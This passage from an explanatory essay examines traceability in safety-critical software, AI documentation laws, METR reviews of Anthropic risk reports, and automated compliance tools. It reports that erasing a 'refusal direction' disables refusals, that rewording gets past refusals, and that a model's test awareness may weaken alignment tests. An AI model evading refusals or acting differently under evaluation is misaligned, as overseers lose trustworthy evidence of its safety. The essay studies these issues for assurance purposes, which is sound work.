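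There is little evidence from regulated industry. *TVR* (2025) uses requirements from a real car project, with links made by its engineers, but covers only two categories of fault message. The model also received examples from the project's other links, which makes the task easier than starting without any. Alturayeif and colleagues tested eight models on aerospace and healthcare material, and expect human analysts to review the links. One public healthcare dataset links requirements to regulations, which is close to what a compliance department needs. Huang's method found 15% of those links, and 33% of the links it proposed were correct. It considered only four candidates per requirement, so it could not have found more than 79% of the links.

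In a live project, a company usually can't calculate what share of the true links a tool has found, because nobody has a complete list of them. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested leading models on linking the goals of the Rust programming language project to discussions in its chat system. Human assessors could judge the links the models proposed but couldn't count the ones the models missed.

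How people write requirements also affects how well the tools work. Hey and Frattini looked for 28 kinds of quality defect in 189 descriptions of software features from eTour and iTrust, and measured how the defects affected five tracing tools. Of the 16 kinds common enough to analyse, 13 had at least a weak effect. Long sentences and negative statements tended to worsen the results, which is a problem for safety requirements because many of them state what a system must not do. Some supposed defects helped. For example, the tools did slightly better when requirements included implementation details, which style guides advise against, presumably because such requirements resemble the code more closely. But a company that wrote its requirements to suit the tool would make them less useful as an independent description of what the code should do. The study's findings are tentative because it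 used only two data sets.

### Students who made good matrices worse

A group of researchers at two American universities ran the main experiments on human checkers. They began with 26 students in a study led by David Cuddeback, published in 2010, and later extended it to 84. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, analyses the results for all 84.

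Each student received a trace matrix for a small program with 32 requirements, 17 tests and 23 true links, and was asked to correct it in about an hour. The researchers had set each matrix's precision and the share of true links it included. The table groups the students by whether each of these measures started above or below 50%. The combined score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to the share of true links found than to precision.

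| Starting matrix | Students | Change in precision (points) | Change in share found (points) | Final combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low share found | 10 | +38 | +34 | 64 |
| Low precision, high share found | 26 | +21 | −11 | 58 |
| High precision, low share found | 14 | −15 | +24 | 51 |
| High precision, high share found | 34 | −2 | −7 | 65 |

Students who started with an accurate matrix made it worse, by about 7 points on the combined score. Those who started with the worst matrices improved them greatly and finished almost level with those who started with the best. The four final scores don't differ significantly. The students seem to have relied mostly on their own judgment. If so, a better tool would have saved them work without making the final matrix more accurate. None of the 84 students recovered the correct matrix, although each true link was found by at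 least one of them.

More diligent checking didn't help either. The 14 students who reported checking nearly every proposed link rejected so many true ones that they finished with 45% of the true links, compared with 65% for the other students. Most of the 14 had started with a matrix containing a high share of the true links, so they had more true links to reject, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the starting matrix.

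The participants were students working with an unfamiliar program, and their extra credit did not depend on the quality of their work. Engineers who know their product should do better. Experience made no significant difference in the experiments, but few of the students had much. Professionals would, however, have to check thousands of proposals instead of a few dozen, which would take more patience.

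The second row of the table is closest to what a language model delivers when told to miss as few links as possible. By rough extrapolation, if checkers changed the 6,780 proposals in the same way, they would keep about 1,580 of the 1,800 true links, and the finished matrix would have about 3,300 links, more than half of them false. An auditor who counted only missing links would still see a great improvement over the records manufacturers deliver now.

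Banerjee and colleagues recommend the more inclusive instructions when completeness matters most, reasoning that people can remove false links but may never discover missed ones. That is reasonable if the checkers are reliable. A company could test this by adding known false links to the list and counting how many its checkers approve.

### Ten suggestions at a time

Lund University's *ImpRec*, a prototype for change impact analysis, requires much less work from its users because engineers at safety-certified companies already record which items each change affects. When a new issue arrives, ImpRec uses text similarity and the network of links from those records to suggest items that the change may affect.

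Borg, Wnuk and colleagues tested a recommendation system for change impact analysis with development teams in Sweden and India (*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*). Its first ten suggestions included about 40% of the items that a change actually affected. Developers said in interviews that the tool was valuable, and usage logs suggested that it could support the analysis in practice.

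An engineer who relied on the ten suggestions alone would miss more than half of the affected items, so ImpRec can't replace the analysis. It can serve as a reminder for someone already doing the analysis, and reading ten suggestions takes only a few minutes. It also gives engineers a practical benefit from forms they would otherwise fill in mainly for certifiers. But ImpRec learns from what earlier engineers recorded, so if they always forgot the nurses' manual, it can't suggest it.

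### Machine-written safety arguments

Some researchers want language models to write the safety argument as well as the links. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed 14 works on using these models for assurance cases and concluded that none had shown that the idea works.

Only eight of the 14 described a test of effectiveness. Some quizzed a model on the notation for drawing arguments, which it could have learned from manuals online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments, or objections to arguments, that people had already written. In one, a model looked for objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the objections in the human version. But the examples were far smaller than the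 material in a real certification, came from published papers, and might have been in the training data.

Models have improved a great deal since that review, so some of its doubts about their competence are probably out of date. Its other objection applies however capable the model is. Graydon and Lehman argue that the hard part of an assurance case is thinking about the system, and "you can't automate away the thinking". Supervising a machine-written argument is a different job from writing one, and researchers don't know how well people do the supervising. Graydon and Lehman also propose a fairer comparison, between a model and a checklist. If the model mainly contributes common patterns of objection, a checklist of those patterns might help an engineer just as much.

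Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, is more hopeful but shares the concern. In his 2025 talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, he argues that automation should remove effort that is merely inefficient, but that removing the effort through which people come to understand their system defeats the purpose.

In Bloomfield's own trials, Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 real safety claims into a logical form that software can process, and altered or lost the meaning of 36 (13%). He also asked Gemini and ChatGPT for possible objections to a safety argument. The dialogue helped him understand the argument, and each model raised points that the other had missed. Neither found the objection he considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. He found the exercise somewhat addictive,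 and warned that it "can displace actual thinking effort".

### A full matrix that nobody thought about

A trace link between requirement SRS-112 and test SYS-58 records that the two belong together, but readers usually take it to mean that somebody compared them and judged the test adequate. That was at least plausible when engineers made links by hand. A tool can propose the link because the texts are similar, and a tired checker can approve it, yet the resulting matrix looks the same as one made by hand.

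Suppose a manufacturer runs such a tool a month before submission. If SYS-58 is the hurried version of the bubble test, with a full millilitre of air, the tool will still link it to SRS-112, because the link is correct. For SRS-118, which has no test, the tool proposes about five tests, all wrong. If the checker wrongly approves each false proposal 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one is approved and the record no longer shows the gap. An engineer filling in the row by hand might have noticed that no one had tested the pump with a blocked tube.

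Once every manufacturer can generate a complete traceability matrix in an afternoon, reviewers would also lose the modest warning they now get from an incomplete one. Safe and unsafe products would both have complete matrices, so the matrix should not change a reviewer's confidence at all.

The strongest reply is that engineers often weren't doing this thinking anyway. If an engineer was going to fill in the matrix just before certification, the tool replaces only clerical work, and the time saved could go into better tests. Links that a tool finds early in a project can also help engineers navigate unfamiliar code, as correct links did in Mäder and Egyed's experiment, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who made them. Both points seem right to me, but they justify using the tool as a search aid, not submitting its output as evidence that somebody checked the tests.

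### Links made while the work is done

Tools that recover links afterwards have to infer what developers had in mind. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all of these tools, from word matching to language models, work retrospectively, and proposes making the links part of the code itself. A tester who writes test SYS-58 to check requirement SRS-112 already knows which requirement it covers and can add the number in a few seconds. Nobody then has to search for the link or reject thousands of false proposals. If a requirement has no test, its number won't appear in any test, so the gap remains visible.

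A language model is more useful in this arrangement as a critic. It can assess whether the test in a declared link verifies the requirement, and it might well notice that a test with a millilitre of air is weak evidence about a 50-microlitre limit. The base rate is also much more favourable. If 1,800 of 2,000 declared links are sound, and the model flags 90% of the 200 bad ones and 5% of the good ones, it raises 270 flags, two thirds of them justified.

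People can also record links during the work without thinking about them, as happened with the automatically filled commit templates at the telecommunications company Fucci studied. A link typed out of habit may be wrong, and any link can go out of date. No experiment seems to have compared links that people recorded as they worked with links that a tool recovered and people checked.

The case for by-product links also assumes that a person does the work. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about 66% of developers used AI assistants or agents to write software, and they note that the resulting code typically has no explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. Agents' descriptions of their changes are not always accurate, but software could log which requirement an agent was working on when it wrote each file. This would produce a fairly reliable record of where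 the code came from with little effort.

Such a log would not show that the agent had understood the requirement. Suppose an agent reads SRS-112 as applying to each bubble separately, when the doctors who asked for it meant the total amount of air over several minutes. Its code lets a stream of 45-microlitre bubbles through but passes the agent's own test, which uses a single 60-microlitre bubble. The agent records the links correctly as it works. To catch the mistake, the manufacturer needs someone who did not write the code to work out the right test from the requirement, and preferably by asking the doctors.

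## What AI laws require developers to document

Suppose the infusion pump's manufacturer replaces air_monitor with a neural network trained on thousands of ultrasound recordings to recognize dangerous bubbles. SRS-112 still sets the limit at 50 microlitres, but an engineer can no longer find that limit in a line of code. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require the manufacturer to document how it trained the network. Several American states have also passed documentation laws, aimed at companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws borrow a good deal from product safety, but few of them require trace links in the sense of DO-178C or the FDA's guidance.

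### High-risk systems in Europe

Most of the AI Act's documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device.

Under Article 11, a company must write technical documentation before it sells such a system and must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents: the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, the risk management measures, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life. Much of this would be familiar to a medical device company. But Annex IV does not require links between these items, so a company could describe a hazard in one chapter and a test in another without recording whether the test relates to the hazard.

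Article 12 uses the word "traceability" in a different sense. It requires that a system can automatically log events while it runs, so that people can reconstruct what it did. The pump's log might show that at 3:14 a.m. the network estimated a bubble at 40 microlitres and let it pass. That would help an investigator, and it might eventually show that the network underestimates bubbles, but it wouldn't connect the requirement to anything the engineers built. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. It resembles ISO 13485, which medical device companies already follow.

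None of the three duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include all three articles. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had a separate duty to keep technical documentation under Article 53 since August 2025.

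One reason for the delay is that many of the supporting standards don't exist yet. White & Case describes many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures as still in development, and the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July. Regulators must presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised European standard, so these standards will in practice determine how detailed a record has to be, much as DO-178C does for aircraft. It is therefore still unclear whether AI developers will have to keep anything like a trace matrix.

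The amendment also extends simplified technical documentation to more small and medium-sized companies. That should help the sort of firm Gilbert Regan studied in Ireland, which didn't know which links to create. But White & Case notes that the simpler route leaves many substantive requirements in place.

### Frontier developers in the United States

The American state laws cover far fewer companies. New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). From 1 January 2027, these large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people,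 or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require this.

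In New York, a large developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is in effect enforcing requirements that the company wrote for itself. An inspector can catch an implementation error by checking whether the company followed its framework, but a weak framework is a requirement error, and the company can comply with it fully.

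The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own, older safety policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a company that risks a fine for every broken promise has good reason to keep its more ambitious plans out of the legal document. But the state then enforces a document that doesn't describe the company's best practice.

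Outsiders will also learn little from the incident reports, because New York exempts them from its public records law. From 2028 the responsible office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information. Wallace and Kuhn were able to read hundreds of individual descriptions in the FDA's messy recall database and sort the faults by type. Nobody outside the state government will be able to do that for AI incidents in New York unless companies or journalists publish the details.

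### Tracing a refusal through a trained model

An AI product contains a good deal of ordinary software, such as the code that checks users' identities, blocks accounts and stores logs. Engineers can trace requirements to this code just as they can in a pump. The comparison also holds for the overall safety argument, in which a developer argues from hazards to safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains what is essentially an assurance case. It supports the conclusion that misalignment poses little risk with eight numbered claims, backed by evidence and sub-claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that safeguards would probably stop certain kinds of harm.

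The comparison breaks down at the model itself. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, and no engineer wrote any of them to fulfil a particular requirement. Take the requirement that a model must refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer can't link it to the lines that implement it, but can link it to other things:

| Link from the requirement to | What is recorded there | Errors the link could expose |
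|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Who might misuse the model, and how | Requirement errors |
| Training choices | Written rules, example refusals, scoring of answers | Implementation errors, if examples contradict the rule |
| Tests before release | Dangerous prompts and the model's answers | Implementation errors; change errors if the team repeats the tests |
| Monitoring in use | Filters, logs, reports of misuse | All three kinds, but only after release |

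The link to training is the nearest equivalent to a link to code, but it is much weaker. Suppose a reviewer follows it and finds 20,000 example conversations meant to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The reviewer can catch mistakes, such as examples where the model complies, but even if every example is right, the reviewer still doesn't know what the model learned from them. It may have learned to refuse requests that contain alarming words, in which case it will answer the same question when it is phrased in scientific terms.

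In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single direction in the model's internal activity that largely controls whether it refuses. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. A developer could record that direction in a trace matrix so that someone could check whether a later version still has it. However, the direction shows how the model refuses but not which requests will trigger a refusal.

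The evidence therefore comes mostly from tests, and a test of a model is weaker evidence than a test of a pump. A pump that stops for a 60-microlitre bubble once will normally do so again, but a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model wrongly helps in 0.5% of attempts. A team that tries 400 dangerous prompts has a 13% chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) of seeing no failures and recording a pass. Someone who tries 500 variations has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers don't pick their prompts at random, which raises their chances further.

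The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of testing may have weakened the results of alignment tests. Ordinary software can do this too, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did when they detected emissions tests, but engineers had deliberately programmed that detection, and a reviewer could find it in the code.

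Errors in an AI model's requirements are at least as hard to find as errors in a pump's. The requirement about biological weapons covers a person who asks for help with a weapon, but someone could ask for innocuous laboratory advice one piece at a time, in separate conversations, and the model would meet its requirement every time. The requirement could also be so broad that the model turns away vaccine developers. A reviewer who knows some biology can use the link to the threat analysis to look for such mistakes. Monitoring across conversations might reveal the first mistake, and complaints from researchers might reveal the second.

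Change errors are the hardest kind for traceability to handle in an AI model. In the pump, an engineer who edits SRS-112 can follow its links and leave the alarm's volume control alone. In a model, all behaviours share the same numbers, so training that improves one may alter any other. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that chat models became more likely to answer harmful requests after further training on ordinary, harmless data. To be accurate, a traceability tool would have to mark every link in the matrix as suspect after every round of training. The practical answer is to repeat all the tests each time, which is laborious, but a computer can run them overnight.

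Backward tracing also works poorly for general-purpose models. In ordinary software, it finds orphans, which are pieces of code that no requirement calls for. But a general-purpose model has many abilities that nobody asked for, and developers have no list of them to trace back from. They find the dangerous ones by testing for them, so an ability that nobody thought to test for doesn't appear in the record.

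A traceability matrix can include a complete link to monitoring even when the monitoring itself has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a commentary on that document, reports that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that detects misuse related to chemical and biological risk. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's retrospective assessment of that risk. A matrix with an entry for "classifier" would presumably have looked the same throughout. But this was an ordinary software and operations problem, the kind that traditional methods handle well, and a daily test that sent a dangerous prompt through the classifier might have revealed it quickly.

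These difficulties limit what an auditor can conclude from records, but they don't make the records useless. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. If a rule demanded thousands of trace links under these conditions, compliance would mostly show that a company can complete the paperwork.

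### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has the longest record of any AI documentation law. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though the figure could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

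Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. Nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% without audit reports broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty. By contrast, a pump manufacturer can't exempt itself from the FDA's rules by deciding that they don't cover its pump.

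*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people who work in and around these audits. It concluded that the law hadn't established an effective auditing regime because it left key terms unclear, including which tools it covers and who counts as an independent auditor. The companies involved settled these questions among themselves.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), a report by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints works poorly here because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

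None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. They show that a documentation duty can fail at a much earlier stage than it did in the medical device audits. Manufacturers gave the FDA faulty trace records, but they did submit records, because they couldn't sell the device without them. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to get a regulator's approval before using a hiring tool. The frontier laws in New York and California require a company to file its framework, but not to wait for approval.

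### What model documentation leaves out

AI developers have voluntarily published documentation for years, usually as a "model card", a short description of what a model is for, how it was trained and where it fails. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation empty.

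The pattern is understandable because a developer knows how the training went and can describe it in a few minutes, while writing about limitations requires looking for them first. But a safety reviewer would need information on limitations and evaluation to link a hazard to a test. Most of the models on the site are small projects that no law covers, so the study is better evidence of what people document voluntarily than of what a large company would submit to a regulator.

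*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Stanford researchers and others, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the questions harder. Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

### What an outside reader saw

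Detailed published documents can still mislead by omission. Anthropic lets METR read versions of its risk reports with passages missing from the public ones, so METR can compare the two. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

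METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the 186-page public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of that version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

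This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. METR didn't inspect the systems behind it, much like an FDA reviewer who has the manufacturer's complete file but not the pump. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

The following month METR published a second comparison, with much more access, on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure, with a central estimate just below two and a higher true figure considered plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true but gave little sign of how close the number was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from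 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, and it has no close parallel in medical devices, where a competitor who learns a pump's bubble limit endangers no one. The public can't see the redacted evidence and has to trust METR's account of it, which is still better than trusting only the company.

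Reading the underlying evidence also turned up plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but judged that the report itself didn't adequately support that conclusion. An auditor who checked only that the claim had a survey attached would have found nothing wrong.

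All of these reviews concern one company, which chose to open its files, so they can't show how much public and private records differ elsewhere. They are relevant to the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, because METR found the weaker monitoring in passages that the public never saw. An auditor who worked only from the published framework and reports would have missed it.

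## Automated compliance tools for AI regulation

The new AI laws require companies to write a lot of documents, which AI models can do quickly and cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) base a policy proposal on this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The two legal scholars usually disagree about AI, as one favours significant regulation and the other prefers a more hands-off approach for now. But they agree that AI progress will also make rules about AI cheaper to follow.

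### An argument about cost and timing

The argument for automated compliance starts with the cost of regulation. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one paper finds that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Lawmakers who fear that costs will hold back AI usually limit a rule to the largest developers, as New York's does. This exempts small companies but doesn't reduce the cost for the companies the rule still covers.

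O'Keefe and Frazier predict that AI agents will take over much of the compliance work done on a computer. Agents could attack other models to find weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents, file reports and track changes in the law. A given level of safety would then cost less, and lawmakers would have to give up less innovation to get it.

The savings help only if the tools exist when the duty begins. The two therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only once software can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply. Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain AI models without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that would make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts currently have to test for these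 abilities by hand, which a small company may not be able to afford. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test can do this for at most $10,000 per model, with false alarm and miss rates of at most 1% each. All of these numbers are placeholders.

*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version published in Lawfare, presents the trigger as a bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit now to accepting it later.

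The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. Software can't guard a data centre, replace the people who manually try to break a model, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release. A dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that detects it, in which case the law would take effect too late. Officials may find it hard to measure how much a tool saves. Nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to make the finding, so a hostile administration could stall. Someone with bad intentions could use the pathogen test as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to control. The paper calls its claim that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases "fairly modest".

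In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects the cost of compliance to fall so close to zero that lawmakers can stop debating it. He argues that most compliance work is simple legal work, and that AI can do part or all of every task the EU's AI Act imposes. Some readers may object that AI makes too many mistakes for this, and Ohm replies that such an AI needs more regulation anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't show that compliance would be cheap.

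Ohm's definition of the burden matters more than his forecast. He counts the paperwork and the judgment that goes into it, but leaves out any changes the law requires to the product itself. For the infusion pump, the cost of documenting the 50-microlitre limit would disappear, but the cost of redesigning the pump for infants would remain. He also concedes that software can't fully take over duties that require people to deal with one another, such as consulting users. For the pump, that would include talking to the nurses on the neonatal ward.

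### What the tools can judge

The best public test of AI models as compliance assessors is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a small language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or dispatching ambulances. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data, logging and human oversight. The researchers steered about a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards some violation. Three people with legal training and ten language models then scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

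Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A one-point tolerance is generous on a five-point scale, but a tool that gave every excerpt a 3 would have been within a point of only 54% of the individual expert scores. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones probably do at least as well.

Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts on every other measure. Leniency is the worse fault for a regulator because an unjustified pass lets the system onto the market, while a false alarm wastes only a few hours.

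The experts did not agree very well with one another either. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Three of the experts rated the same credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. A model that matches the median of such a panel is useful because it reads a file about as well as a sensible lawyer, but neither has seen the system the file describes.

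Security certification already has a market for automated compliance documents. Companies that buy business software commonly ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's security controls. Start-ups sell software that gathers the evidence and drafts much of the material, and they promise to cut months of work to days. One of them, Delve, told investors and customers that its AI agents would run compliance work in the background. It claimed more than 500 client companies in Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025).

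In March 2026, an anonymous accuser writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company Delve had faked compliance for hundreds of customers. According to Chio's summary of the allegations in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026), 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in a leaked spreadsheet were supposedly almost identical, down to the grammatical errors. Draft reports supposedly contained test conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence, and Delve supposedly invented minutes of board meetings. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, adds the allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real testing.

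Delve's founders deny the allegations and call the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The allegations were still unproven when Chio wrote in late May. Chio runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

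Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. A template could explain identical wording, and even identical mistakes, but not a test result that predates the test, so that allegation is the most important. Whether or not the allegations are true, the customers of Delve's customers had accepted the reports as proof of security, and they could not tell a real audit from an invented one by reading them.

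The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, sees a problem that extends beyond Delve. It says some audit firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. As a result, clients with different risks may receive identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Neither the AICPA nor the vendors appear to have published figures on the platforms' accuracy.

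### Where cheaper records help

Cost was the main obstacle to tracing in Ruiz and colleagues' survey, and the small device makers in Ireland often did not know which links they needed. A tool that reads a standard and lists the missing items would help both groups.

The cost of compliance for AI developers is uncertain. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate that assessing one system under the AI Act costs €7,500 and takes at most two and a half days. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites a figure of up to €400,000 for complying with the whole Act, for some kinds of system. If most of a company's bill resembles the first figure, automation has little to save. If it resembles the second, the savings depend on how much of the work is writing. For example, if writing takes 60% of the hours and testing and redesign take the rest, a tool that cuts the writing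 by 95% lowers total hours by 57%, a large saving that still leaves 43% of the work.

O'Keefe and Frazier plot a curve on which a given level of safety assurance becomes cheaper each year. But compliance documents may provide less assurance once they are cheap to produce. *AIReg-Bench* incidentally provides evidence of this. A small model wrote files for 120 systems that do not exist, and experts gave them a median realism rating of 4 out of 5. In 111 of 360 judgments, an expert gave the described system the highest score for compliance. Those scores were reasonable given the text, and the researchers wanted the files to be realistic. But the results mean that a company with no risk management could generate a file describing excellent risk management for almost nothing.

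A careless company could always fake such a file, but doing so by hand took effort and usually left gaps that helped reviewers decide where to look. Generated files, like generated trace matrices, lack that signal.

Making documents easier to produce also doesn't correct a wrong requirement, such as one based on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. AI models may well help engineers find wrong requirements, for example by generating objections, as Bloomfield's models did. But a rule that rewards complete documents gives a company no reason to look for objections.

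The trigger is also hard to validate. To show that a test misses at most 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss, by the same 3/n rule that applied to flight hours. Nobody has 300 models known to help beginners make pathogens, and building them would be unwise. Testers could use stand-ins, such as models trained to teach harmless laboratory skills, but the result would then depend on how closely the stand-ins resemble dangerous models.

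Officials can't check a 1% error rate for broadly worded duties when experts give the same file scores as different as 1 and 5. The trigger therefore suits the AI Act's demand for adequate risk management much less than it suits rules with a definite answer that someone can establish independently, such as whether a model passes a specified test or whether a company filed a report within 72 hours.

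O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools properly, with fewer inspections or a legal presumption that they complied. This is the riskiest part of the proposal. They would deny the reward to a company that gives its tool false or incomplete information, but regulators usually discover false information by inspecting. The AICPA worried about auditors who similarly treated a respectable tool as a reason to look less closely.

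### Checks that never stop

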